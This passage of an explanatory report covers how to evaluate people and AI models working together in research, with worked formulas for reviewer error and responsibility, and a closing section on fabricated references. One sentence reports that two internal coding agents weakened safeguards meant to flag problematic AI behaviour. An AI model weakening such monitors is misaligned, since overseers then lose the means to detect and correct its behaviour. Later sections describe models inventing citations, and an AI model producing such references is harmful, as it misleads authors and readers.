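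These figures come from real work with recent models, which is a great advantage over most trials. However, they do not quite measure the models, because researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI cautions that those choices may have changed. If researchers learned between March and October what agents do well, the rate would have risen even with the same models. This is a flaw in the data for forecasting what models can do, but better delegation is a real improvement in the joint system, and it would be useful to know how much of the rise it explains.

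The success rate also does not show how much time the researchers saved, because somebody has to find out which attempts succeeded. Suppose that a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes c hours, and the person does the task from scratch whenever the attempt has failed. With a success rate of 46%, the expected time is

c + 0.54 × 3 hours

This is less than three hours only if c is below 1.38 hours, or about 83 minutes. For a task of the same length, the limit would be 45 minutes at 25%, OpenAI's figure for writing the code that serves models, and 2 hours 22 minutes at 79%, its figure for monitoring training runs. The calculation is too pessimistic when a failed attempt contains useful work, and too optimistic when the checker accepts a failure as a success.

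Such mistakes can go unnoticed even in results that a company publishes. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematical manuscripts the day after releasing them, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This shows that they value the agents highly, but the question was hypothetical, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. The programmers in METR's study were wrong about whether AI had made them faster.

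Measuring a whole laboratory's output comes closer to assessing people and models working together. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. However, the analysis had no comparison group, and the gains may not carry over to research with less clearly defined goals.

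### How a better model can lead to a worse result

When a person reviews a model's answers, two things can go wrong. The reviewer can miss an error or change a right answer into a wrong one. Let e be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils. Then

joint error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

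This is the undetected error rate of a system with one reviewer. Suppose that e = 0.10, d = 0.6 and f = 0.05. The joint error is

0.10 × 0.4 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.040 + 0.045 = 8.5%

The developer then releases a better model that makes half as many errors, so e falls to 0.05. The reviewer comes to trust it and catches only 20% of its errors:

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.040 + 0.0475 = 8.75%

The model makes half as many errors in the second case, but the final results are slightly worse. In the first case, the review reduced the error rate from 10% to 8.5%. In the second, it raised the rate from 5% to 8.75%, so the laboratory would have done better to publish the model's answers unreviewed.

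Reduced vigilance is only part of the reason. Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, or ed > (1 − e)f. With the new model, a reviewer who still caught 60% of the errors would correct 3% of all answers and change another 4.75% from right to wrong, leaving a joint error of 6.75%. As models improve, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil, so needless changes matter more.

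The example may also be unfair to trusting reviewers, who probably make fewer changes of both kinds. If f fell to 0.01 along with the drop in d, the joint error would be 4.95%, almost the same as the model's own 5%. The laboratory would then be paying for, and might be counting on, a review that did little harm and almost no good.

There is good evidence that people stop checking carefully when they have a better model. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of different quality to help them assess job applications. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites Bansal and colleagues' 2021 finding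 that making an AI as accurate as possible can make the human-AI team less effective, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment that gives values for d and f. In it, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms and were shown suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced group chose the right category only 20% of the time and the most experienced group 46%, which are their values of d. When the suggestion was right, each group chose a different category about a fifth of the time, which is f. The results show that a d of 0.2 is realistic even for trained people doing their own job. They do not show that d falls as a model improves, because the experiment did not vary the quality of the suggestions.

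Trust can also decline with use. In the laboratory trial, participants who had models found them less helpful in week 8 than in week 2, while the group without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. These models often made mistakes that eventually spoiled an experiment. Over-reliance is probably a greater danger when a model is nearly always right, or when nobody discovers its mistakes.

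A reviewer could save effort by checking only the answers to which a model gives low confidence, if its stated confidence is a good guide to whether they are right. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were after each attempt to reproduce a result. Their average confidence was 32%, although 93% of the attempts were correct. Underconfidence alone would not matter much, since a reviewer could still start with the lowest ratings. But none of the agents seemed to do better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The agents reported lower confidence after more of their commands had failed, but those failures had no connection with whether the final answer was right.

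### What developers have to test

The leading AI companies have promised to measure how much their models would help someone do serious harm. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to track whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic's promise to track whether a model can "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. "Counterfactual" assistance means help beyond what the same people could do without the model. But the companies use different tasks, criteria and ways of reporting, which makes their results hard to compare. Many of the studies have also been small or lacked a control group.

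Researchers call this gain uplift, but they don't all define it the same way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a paper from the research organisation RAND, which counts any improvement in human performance, with the UK AI Safety Institute, which is concerned with harmful tasks. A hospital or a physics department may therefore learn nothing about its own work from a developer's statement that a model provides no significant uplift.

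OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 is more directly relevant to research. A model reaches the framework's first threshold for AI self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This threshold concerns what people can do with the model. The share of tasks that agents complete unaided is relevant evidence, but it is not enough, because an assistant that completes half of its tasks is worth much less if its work takes an hour to check than if it takes five minutes.

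The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter commit to evaluating those models with state-of-the-art methods, and with tools and scaffolds comparable to those the models will have in use. The code lists human uplift studies as one possible method, alongside question sets, benchmarks and adversarial testing. A signatory therefore has to do something like the second test but can usually choose whether to do the third.

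The code names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. None of them covers a laboratory that publishes false results because its reviewers trusted a good model too much. A safety code can reasonably begin with catastrophes, but somebody else then has to measure that risk. An expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought that even "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet".

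A test for harmful uplift also needs a different standard of proof from a test of research quality. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend trials with a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold gain. The laboratory trial meets part of this standard despite its disappointing completion rates. Its confidence interval for the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the control group's success rate, so it excludes a fivefold gain for similar novices using models from mid-2025. It does not exclude a doubling, which would matter a great deal to a laboratory deciding whether to buy the model.

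*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends giving up on statistical power altogether and instead describing in detail how a model changes what people do. This is too pessimistic, since a regulator may well have to decide whether a developer can release a model. But the 22 smaller steps in Hong's trial revealed more than the single measure of success, and only a description of the medical conversations could have shown where the right diagnosis was lost.

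### Testing the joint system, and what it costs

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that evaluators should more often test people and AI solving a task together. They call these tests centaur evaluations. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* explains that each one specifies who takes part, what they and the model can see and do, and how to score the result. The score for model i is then a function of two resources,

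Y = fᵢ(K, L)

where K is the amount of computing and L is the number of minutes of human time. Setting L to zero gives the score of the model alone, and setting K to zero gives the score of people alone.

The function also shows how another minute of human time changes the error rate. If each review in the earlier example takes ten minutes, that time lowers the error rate by 1.5 points with the old model, an average of 0.15 points per minute, but raises it by 3.75 points with the new one. A laboratory that knew this could move its reviewers to work that the model does badly, or give them something better to compare the answers with. The Stanford project is still preparing its own evaluations and has no results yet.

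Kulveit and colleagues propose a first experiment with real problems from open-source software. Some participants would work alone, some would work with an AI in real time, and some would hand the task to an AI and review the result later. An AI would also work alone. The evaluators would record when people accepted or overrode a suggestion and whether they were right to, which would give d and f directly. They would also test participants without AI before and after the experiment to see whether working with it had made them better or worse.

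Trials with people are expensive, but a laboratory can reduce the expense by measuring the parts of the formula instead of the overall error rate. To distinguish an overall error rate of 8.5% from one of 8.75% with the usual standards (80% power and a 5% significance level), it would need nearly 200,000 reviewed results with each model. It could detect the fall in d from 0.6 to 0.2 with about 25 planted errors before the change of model and 25 after. Estimating f would take more right answers than that, but these are easier to obtain. The planted errors have to resemble the ones that the model really makes.

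People also vary, which makes results noisy and hard to reproduce. In the laboratory trial, some participants hardly used the models and others exchanged more than a million tokens (short pieces of text) with them, yet heavier users did no better at growing cells. Kulveit and colleagues suggest comparing each person with themselves, and consider skill at working with AI a particularly important difference to measure. Averages can hide differences between people that matter to a laboratory, because its results depend on its own reviewers. The radiologists' d varied with experience from 0.20 to 0.46, and a hospital would want to know which figure was closer to its own staff's.

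Keeping a control group from using AI is also hard in practice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, notes that participants in the control group can use a commercial model after hours, and that ordinary search engines now include AI. Hong's team blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and network, but four of the 76 people in the control group still reported using them occasionally. Leaving those four out did not change the conclusions.

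The hardest objection to answer is that trials with people are too slow. GPT-5 came out on the 28th day of the laboratory trial, so the best model available to participants changed partway through. By the time Hong and colleagues published, six months after the trial ended, developers had released newer models. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials, and running trials with people only for spot checks and worrying predictions. This would save a lot of time, but it requires a stable relationship between benchmark scores and uplift, and in the medical trial models scored near-perfectly while the people using them showed no gain. Fitting the formula would also take many more trials than anyone has run.

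Trials with simulated people would be faster still. Kulveit and colleagues would use them for early screening, but warn that current language models probably understate human biases and fatigue. Those are among the main reasons d falls, so a simulated reviewer may be least realistic in the respect that a laboratory needs to test.

A joint score could also hide what a model can do when nobody is supervising it. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A trial with attentive users might never have revealed this. Supporters of joint evaluation do not dispute the point. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's method includes a score for the AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues would keep cheap standalone tests for every model, use simulated partners during development, and run trials with real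 people mainly as a model nears release.

Standalone tests are also becoming harder to do well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. A laboratory that adopts a new model may therefore have only a rough idea of e. It can still measure d by planting errors and counting how many its own reviewers catch. It should repeat that test whenever the model changes, because the old value of d was measured while reviewers were checking a different model.

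## From cause to blame: tracing a failure and deciding who is responsible

A laboratory that plants errors to test its reviewers knows where each one is, but after a real failure, somebody has to find the step that caused it, often in a log of many messages between agents. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether language models can find that step. Once the step is correctly identified, the laboratory knows what to repair, but the person who has to answer for the result may have had no part in that step.

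### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs in which a team of AI agents failed to answer a real-world question. Of these logs, 126 come from teams designed by an algorithm and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and have up to 130.

For each log, three experts named the responsible agent and the "decisive error". An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. The experts spent 84 hours on the labeling and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

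The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same agent and step. It was best at naming the agent (53.5% correct) when it read the whole log at once, and best at naming the step (14.2%) when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. Random guessing would have averaged about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step. On the longest logs, GPT-4o almost never found the right step. But each method correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that made decisive errors most often. That helps an engineer decide which agent to improve, even if the diagnosis of any single run is unreliable.

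Results have improved greatly since then. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, first use a filter trained on successful runs to select the most unusual fifth of the steps, then show a model only those steps and their neighbours. Their best combination identifies the right agent in 72.3% of all 184 logs and the right step in 50.0%. *DeFA* (2026), which traces what each step drew on and what it affected, reaches 52.7% accuracy in identifying the step.

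Newer models also do better when simply asked to identify the source of a failure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report that Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the hand-built system's logs, but the right step in only 36%. GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52% of the short logs. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 28 and 63 logs, so a difference of a few points means little.

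The step that caused a failure is harder to find partly because the consequences of a mistake can look worse than the mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that clicks on the wrong link at step 12 and spends later steps trying to recover. A model looking for the worst step may choose one of the failed attempts to recover.

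Long logs also make failures harder to trace. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 50 failures whose records have a median length of 286,000 tokens, and found that models tend to settle early on a plausible cause. Telling Claude Opus 4.8 to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet read raised its score from 0.47 to 0.61 out of 1. On short logs, where little was left to read, the same instruction often made models abandon a correct answer.

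The experts' labels are also open to dispute. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who marked the faulty steps in 289 logs disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert may think the agents should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting from code, so they fault different steps. The paper argues that models scored badly on earlier benchmarks largely because those benchmarks accepted only one answer.

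Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked 596 failed runs by customer-service agents and found only 66 in which some action had put the goal out of reach. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. Benchmark labels usually place the failure in such runs at the end, so a rule that always names the last step matches those labels 67% to 96% of the time on their data, without using the log's contents. A reviewer who misses a check also fails by omission, and the log may show only that the reviewer approved the work.

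### Correcting one step and running the rest again

An investigator can test a diagnosis by correcting the suspected step and letting the agents continue. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a replay in which the software restarts the system on the original task. Until the suspected step, the software checks that each call matches the record and returns the recorded result. It then inserts the correction, and the agents and tools run live from there.

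The live part can turn out differently by chance. In one system for mathematical problems, *MASIF* (2026) reports that 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when researchers replayed them with no correction at all. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore run each replay five times with the correction and five times with the original step:

effect of the correction = success rate with it − success rate without it

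In one of their cases, an agent in a simulated online shop had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It paid the refunds, emailed the customer and finished after 44 steps, but the email was incomplete. Thirteen models each proposed one correction. These are some of the results:

| Correction | Successes with it | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
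| Step 42: change the amount of a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Step 43: send a different email | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Correcting either step 34 or step 43 can make the run succeed. The rule used in Who&When would select step 34 because it is earlier, while an engineer who wanted the most reliable repair would choose step 43. The replays don't determine which is *the* cause. Likewise, in the lake study, either a better script or a reviewer with the raw log might have prevented the false warming.

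Sometimes fixing a failure takes more than one correction. In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) look for all the smallest sets of corrections that restore success. In 24 arithmetic tasks, they corrupted the numbers that one or both of two agents sent to a third. Correcting either message was enough in some tasks, while others needed both corrected. Testing one message at a time missed every case that needed two corrections. Their method found all the sets, but it relied on having the uncorrupted messages to put back, which someone investigating a real failure would not have.

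### Two measures of causal responsibility

Suppose an AI model makes an error in an analysis. A second model and a researcher both review the analysis and approve it, and the laboratory publishes it. How much did the two models and the researcher each contribute to the published error?

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, answer this by counting changes. A part's degree of responsibility is

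1 ÷ (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that part alone. For example, if a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter could have changed the result, so k = 0 and each has responsibility 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before one supporter's vote mattered, so each has responsibility 1/6.

Another measure comes from Lloyd Shapley's work on dividing a group's gains among its members. All three parts are assumed to start out behaving correctly and then fail one at a time, in some order. The part whose failure lets the error into print gets the credit for that order. A part's Shapley share is the fraction of all possible orders in which it gets the credit.

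First, suppose that both reviewers had to approve, so either could have stopped the error. The laboratory would not have published it if the model had been right or if either reviewer had refused, so for each of the three, k = 0 and the responsibility is 1. In the Shapley calculation, the last to fail always gets the credit, because the error gets through only after all three have failed. Each of the three comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each has a share of 1/3.

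Now suppose that one approval was enough. The model still has responsibility 1, because nothing false would have appeared without its error. But if the researcher alone had refused, the second model's approval would still have let the error through. The second model would have to refuse first, so k = 1 for the researcher, whose responsibility is 1/2. The same is true of the second model. The six orders give the Shapley shares:

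| Order of failure | Whose failure lets the error through |
|---|---|
| Model, reviewer, researcher | Reviewer |
| Model, researcher, reviewer | Researcher |
| Reviewer, model, researcher | Model |
| Reviewer, researcher, model | Model |
| Researcher, model, reviewer | Model |
| Researcher, reviewer, model | Model |

Here "reviewer" means the second model. The first model has a share of 4/6, or 2/3, and each reviewer has 1/6.

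The measures suit different purposes. Shapley shares always add up to 1, which helps when dividing a fixed cost, such as the bill for repeating an experiment. Chockler and Halpern's numbers add up to 3 in the first case and 2 in the second, but they show where a single change would have been enough. Shapley shares don't always show this. In Li and colleagues' tasks with two corrupted messages, each message gets a share of 1/2 whether one correction would have been enough or both were needed.

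Neither number measures blame. A reviewer who spent two days on the analysis gets the same number as one who never opened it. The numbers also depend on whom the analyst includes. Suppose we add the head of the laboratory, who decided that one approval was enough. If the head had required two, either reviewer could have stopped the error by refusing. With the head included, the model's Shapley share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although its behaviour is the same, and the two reviewers and the head get 1/6 each.

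A laboratory could also shrink everyone's share by adding reviewers. If nine reviewers must all approve, each has a Shapley share of 1/10, compared with 1/2 for a single reviewer, even though any one of them could still have stopped the error.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the responsibility a person could expect to bear, given what they believed when they acted. If both approvals were necessary and the researcher expected the second model to approve, the researcher would expect to bear full responsibility, a degree of 1, for any error. If they thought there was a 5% chance of an error, their degree of blame is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. If they should have known that such analyses are wrong 30% of the time, one could argue for 0.30 instead. Chockler and Halpern accept that what a person ought to have known may matter, but their formula cannot determine what the person ought to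 have known.

### How much the person contributed to the decisions

A laboratory may also want to know whether its researcher usually makes any difference. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer (2020), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction With Automation*, measure the human's share of a decision made with an automated system. In a simple case, it is

human share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

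where Z is the final decision and Y is the system's recommendation. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision, measured in bits, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known.

Suppose the second model recommends publishing half of the analyses, and the researcher follows its recommendations 95% of the time, whether they are to publish or to reject. H(Z) is then 1 bit, and the remaining uncertainty is

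−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

so the human share is 29%. If the researcher follows 99% of the recommendations, it falls to 8%. If the researcher always follows them, it is zero, even with the researcher's signature on every decision.

This score can reveal that a supposed human check has become a formality, but it does not measure how good the check is. An expert who examined every analysis carefully and always agreed with an excellent model would also score zero, while a researcher who decided by tossing a coin would score 100%. An average over many decisions also does not show what the person contributed to any one of them. In later experiments, Douer and Meyer found that people who were poor at a task relied too little on a much better system and made the results worse by taking on too large a share of the decisions.

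### Can a laboratory be responsible, or only its members?

The laboratory's agents produce twelve analyses a week, and the head requires the researcher to approve each one before publication. A careful check takes three working days, the time the Purdue researchers allowed for each item from their agent swarm. The researcher skims all twelve and approves them, and one turns out to be wrong.

The philosopher Ronald Giere would look for the responsible party among the people (*The Role of Agency in Distributed Cognitive Systems*, 2006). He accepts that a system such as the Hubble Space Telescope, with its instruments, computers and staff, can carry out a cognitive task as a whole, but he attributes agency only to its human members. If we said the whole system intends or knows things, we would also have to ask whether it is conscious and whether we could hold it responsible. Giere thinks we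 can explain how the system works without raising these questions.

On his view, a laboratory cannot blame only the agents. But the view does not single out the researcher, because the head who set the workload and the engineer who built the review step are people too. An investigator who traces the log back to the nearest human and stops there is applying a rule that is not part of his view.

Christian List and Philip Pettit (2011) argue in *Group Agency* that an organised group can be fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. One of their reasons is that a group's decision can differ from what most of its members think.

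Suppose that three members of a laboratory have to decide whether to publish. The policy is to publish if the data and the analysis are both sound:

| Member | Are the data sound? | Is the analysis sound? | Should we publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the laboratory votes on the two questions separately, it publishes even though two of its three members think it shouldn't. If the result is wrong, Ben and Chloe can each truthfully say they saw a problem. Something like this could easily happen in a team that divides its checks by expertise and never asks anyone for an overall judgement.

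For the researcher with twelve analyses, this approach is better than looking for one guilty person. The laboratory knew how many analyses its agents produced and could have slowed them down or hired more reviewers. List and Pettit don't think that holding a group responsible excuses its members, though the usual objection is that individuals can hide behind the group. The argument works better for a laboratory than for the joint system. A laboratory has a head, a budget and a reputation, so it can explain an error and pay for the correction. Two models, a script and a researcher who happened to work on the same result may be unable to do either as a unit.

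### Is there a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn may leave nobody to blame. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they understand and control its behaviour well enough. A machine that keeps learning can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted or prevented. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or face harms for which nobody is justly responsible.

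The researcher's case seems to fit. They did not know about the error, the agent's developer could not have foreseen it, and the head of the laboratory had never seen the analysis. But Matthias's argument is much stronger for a particular error than for errors in general. If each analysis has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among twelve is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

The head of the laboratory could have predicted that it would soon publish a wrong analysis, even though nobody could have predicted which one. Making that prediction requires a rough idea of the error rate, which a laboratory that has just adopted a new model may not have. In that case, the reasonable criticism is that the laboratory published before finding out its error rate.

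Deborah Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, makes a broader version of this point. She argues that whether a gap opens depends on the practices people set up around a technology, and that they can decide someone will answer for it even if its behaviour is unpredictable. Daniel Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that our ways of holding people responsible are more varied and flexible than those who see a gap assume.

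In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility that can be missing: deserving blame, being able to explain one's conduct to others, answering to the public as an official, and feeling obliged to prevent harm. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. If a careful team publishes an error that no reasonable check would have found, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but someone can still have a duty to explain and correct it. Journals already assign that duty to the authors. The fourth gap may be the most serious in the researcher's laboratory, where the head relies on the researcher's approval, the researcher relies on the second model, and nobody feels that preventing errors is their job.

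### When the nearest person takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when a complex system fails, protecting the technology. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. After both, public attention focused on the operators, though they had only limited control over what the automation did and what information it gave them.

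The researcher is in this position if the laboratory announces that "human error in review" caused the mistake and changes nothing. But the idea only describes where blame tends to fall, and the person may still have done something wrong. The safety board, for instance, faulted the officers of the *Royal Majesty* as well as their company and the design of the ship's bridge.

The researcher is not to blame for failing to check all twelve analyses, which would have meant doing 36 days of checking in a week, but may have been able to refuse to approve them or to write "not checked" beside most of them. The formal measures count an approval as a cause because a person can withhold it without having found an error. If the laboratory would have accepted an honest "not checked", the researcher is answerable for giving a false assurance. If a previous reviewer had lost their job for slowing things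 down, much more of the blame belongs to the person who made the researcher choose between giving that assurance and risking dismissal.

Hindsight makes judgements of blame harsher. Canale and Soulis tested four models both as investigators, which were told that a run had failed, and as live supervisors, which were not. On the same 62 failures, corrections by GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 percentage points when it was investigating but by only 30.6 when it was supervising. The other three models showed no clear difference, so the effect is not general, but it is still a reason not to assume that a reviewer should have seen in advance what an investigator can see afterwards. A fair test of the reviewer would be to mix the flawed analysis with sound ones, give other reviewers the same few minutes to check it, and count how many find the error.

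### What an approval would have to involve

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that people supervising an agent need adequate knowledge of what it can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and the ability to intervene in time to matter. They draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. They object that companies offer users pause buttons and approval prompts, which are forms of intervention, without the knowledge, observation and control that would make them useful.

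Seifert and Hutchins's conditions for noticing an error on a ship's bridge also include knowledge and access, but not control, because they were studying how people detect errors. Without control, a researcher may spot a problem but be unable to delay publication. Attention is not a separate one of Passi and Singh's four components, though it is what the researcher with twelve analyses lacks most. Passi and Singh do cover it in their recommendations, where they tell organisations to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise for it. They also want developers to make it easier to connect an agent's output to the work that produced it, and organisations to secure the right to inspect the records after a failure.

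Their fieldwork also suggests why reading the final report is not enough. Scientists trust a result partly because it comes from an accepted method, but an agent may change its method as it works. A shortcut or misaligned data can also produce a result that looks correct. The researcher who approves such a result may be vouching for a method the agent never followed.

A single signature also combines the three facts that Stoyanov and Ilieva separate. For the faulty analysis, agents did the work, nobody completed the required examination, and the researcher took responsibility. The laboratory should therefore not have presented the claim as warranted, even if a human assistant had done the work.

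Stoyanov and Ilieva also require the responsible person to have "guidance control", an idea they take from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. That person must be able to ask for more evidence, correct the work, send it back or reject it, and must do so when there is good reason. They write that "formal attribution without substantive control" does not satisfy the obligations, so a laboratory cannot solve the problem just by naming somebody. This turns Elish's warning into a rule that a laboratory can apply before anything goes wrong.

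The standard is demanding but achievable. The researcher must understand the essential evidence and reasoning well enough to defend the claim or withdraw it, but need not repeat every technical operation. To make this practical, Stoyanov and Ilieva propose that the AI system record its significant steps and the grounds for each as it works, and that the researcher follow the record in order, asking for more detail wherever a step is unclear. They acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its conclusion, so the researcher also needs something outside the record to compare it with, such as the raw data. They also reject leaving the checking to peer reviewers, whose job is to scrutinise work that its authors have already examined.

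The framework's weak point is that it records the examination only as complete or incomplete. Under pressure, the researcher could tick "complete" twelve times a week, however thorough each examination was. A more informative record would include what the researcher compared with what, how long it took, and who decided how much time was available. The last entry would record the head's decision alongside the researcher's.

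The head could also calculate the checking time in advance. Twelve analyses a week at three days each require 36 days of checking, which is full-time work for seven people and part-time work for an eighth. With only one reviewer, the laboratory can verify and publish about five of the 36 analyses its agents produce every three weeks. It can keep the other 31 as unverified drafts or tell the agents to produce fewer.

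## Fabricated references and the rule that authors answer for everything

Journals hold the named authors accountable for the whole paper, including the parts an AI system wrote, whatever their laboratory decides about checking. Fabricated references are a good test of this rule. Language models sometimes invent a reference with a plausible title, authors, a journal and a year. Unlike the flaw in Hsu's physics paper, this error takes no special expertise to find, because anyone can look for the cited work. Yet two audits in 2026 showed that authors, editors and referees had let through a great many such references.

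### From the model to the index

Suppose the lake researcher asks a model for a source to support the claim that sensors of this type stay accurate for ten years. The model supplies a convincing reference to a paper that nobody ever wrote. These people and systems then handle it:

| Who handles the reference | What they could compare it with |
|---|---|
| Author | The cited paper itself, by opening it and finding the passage |
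| Co-authors | The cited paper, or their own knowledge of who works on sensors |
| Editor | A registry of publications, or the reference lists of other papers |
| Referees | The literature they know |
| Typesetter | The cited publisher's record, when adding a link |
| Index | Its own entry for the cited paper |

Fabricated references usually start with a request for citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes tests of ten commercial models. When prompts did not ask for citations, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal one. The paper therefore treats fabrication as a response to being asked to cite.

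*AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) reports that Maxim Topaz, who develops AI for health care at Columbia University, routinely used AI tools to polish the grammar and formatting of his papers. A few weeks after he submitted one of them, the journal asked about a reference, and he discovered that the tool had inserted a source that did not exist. Perhaps a text full of citations can prompt a model to add another. Topaz knew that models invent references and still missed this one. Even if an author checks every reference, running the text through such a tool again may change the list.

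Co-authors see the reference list too, but they can easily assume that whoever added a reference has read it. The editor has less reason to trust the list. Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told *Nature* that she rejected 25% of about 100 submissions in January because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to compare each submission's references with published bibliographies, then looks up by hand any with odd or partial matches.

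Referees who do not recognize a cited title may assume it is a real paper they have not read. Fortune (2026) reports that invented references passed peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference that accepted about a quarter of main-track submissions.

When a typesetter adds links to the references, a link that leads nowhere is another warning sign. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* describes an editorial in which many Google Scholar links led to a page saying the article could not be found, and others led to articles by different people. The editorial also paraphrased real articles and credited the passages to invented ones, so a reader who recognised the ideas would have had no reason to doubt them.

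Once a paper with a fabricated reference is published, Google Scholar may create an entry for the invented work because the paper cites it. The next author who looks up the work will find that entry and may take it as confirmation that the work exists.

### Counting references that do not exist

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles. The researchers searched two large databases for the referenced titles and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove items that were not academic works and repair badly extracted titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. They searched for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

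Some real works are missing from the databases, so the study used the rate of unmatched references before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess above it as invented. The rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trends continued to the end of the year, these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

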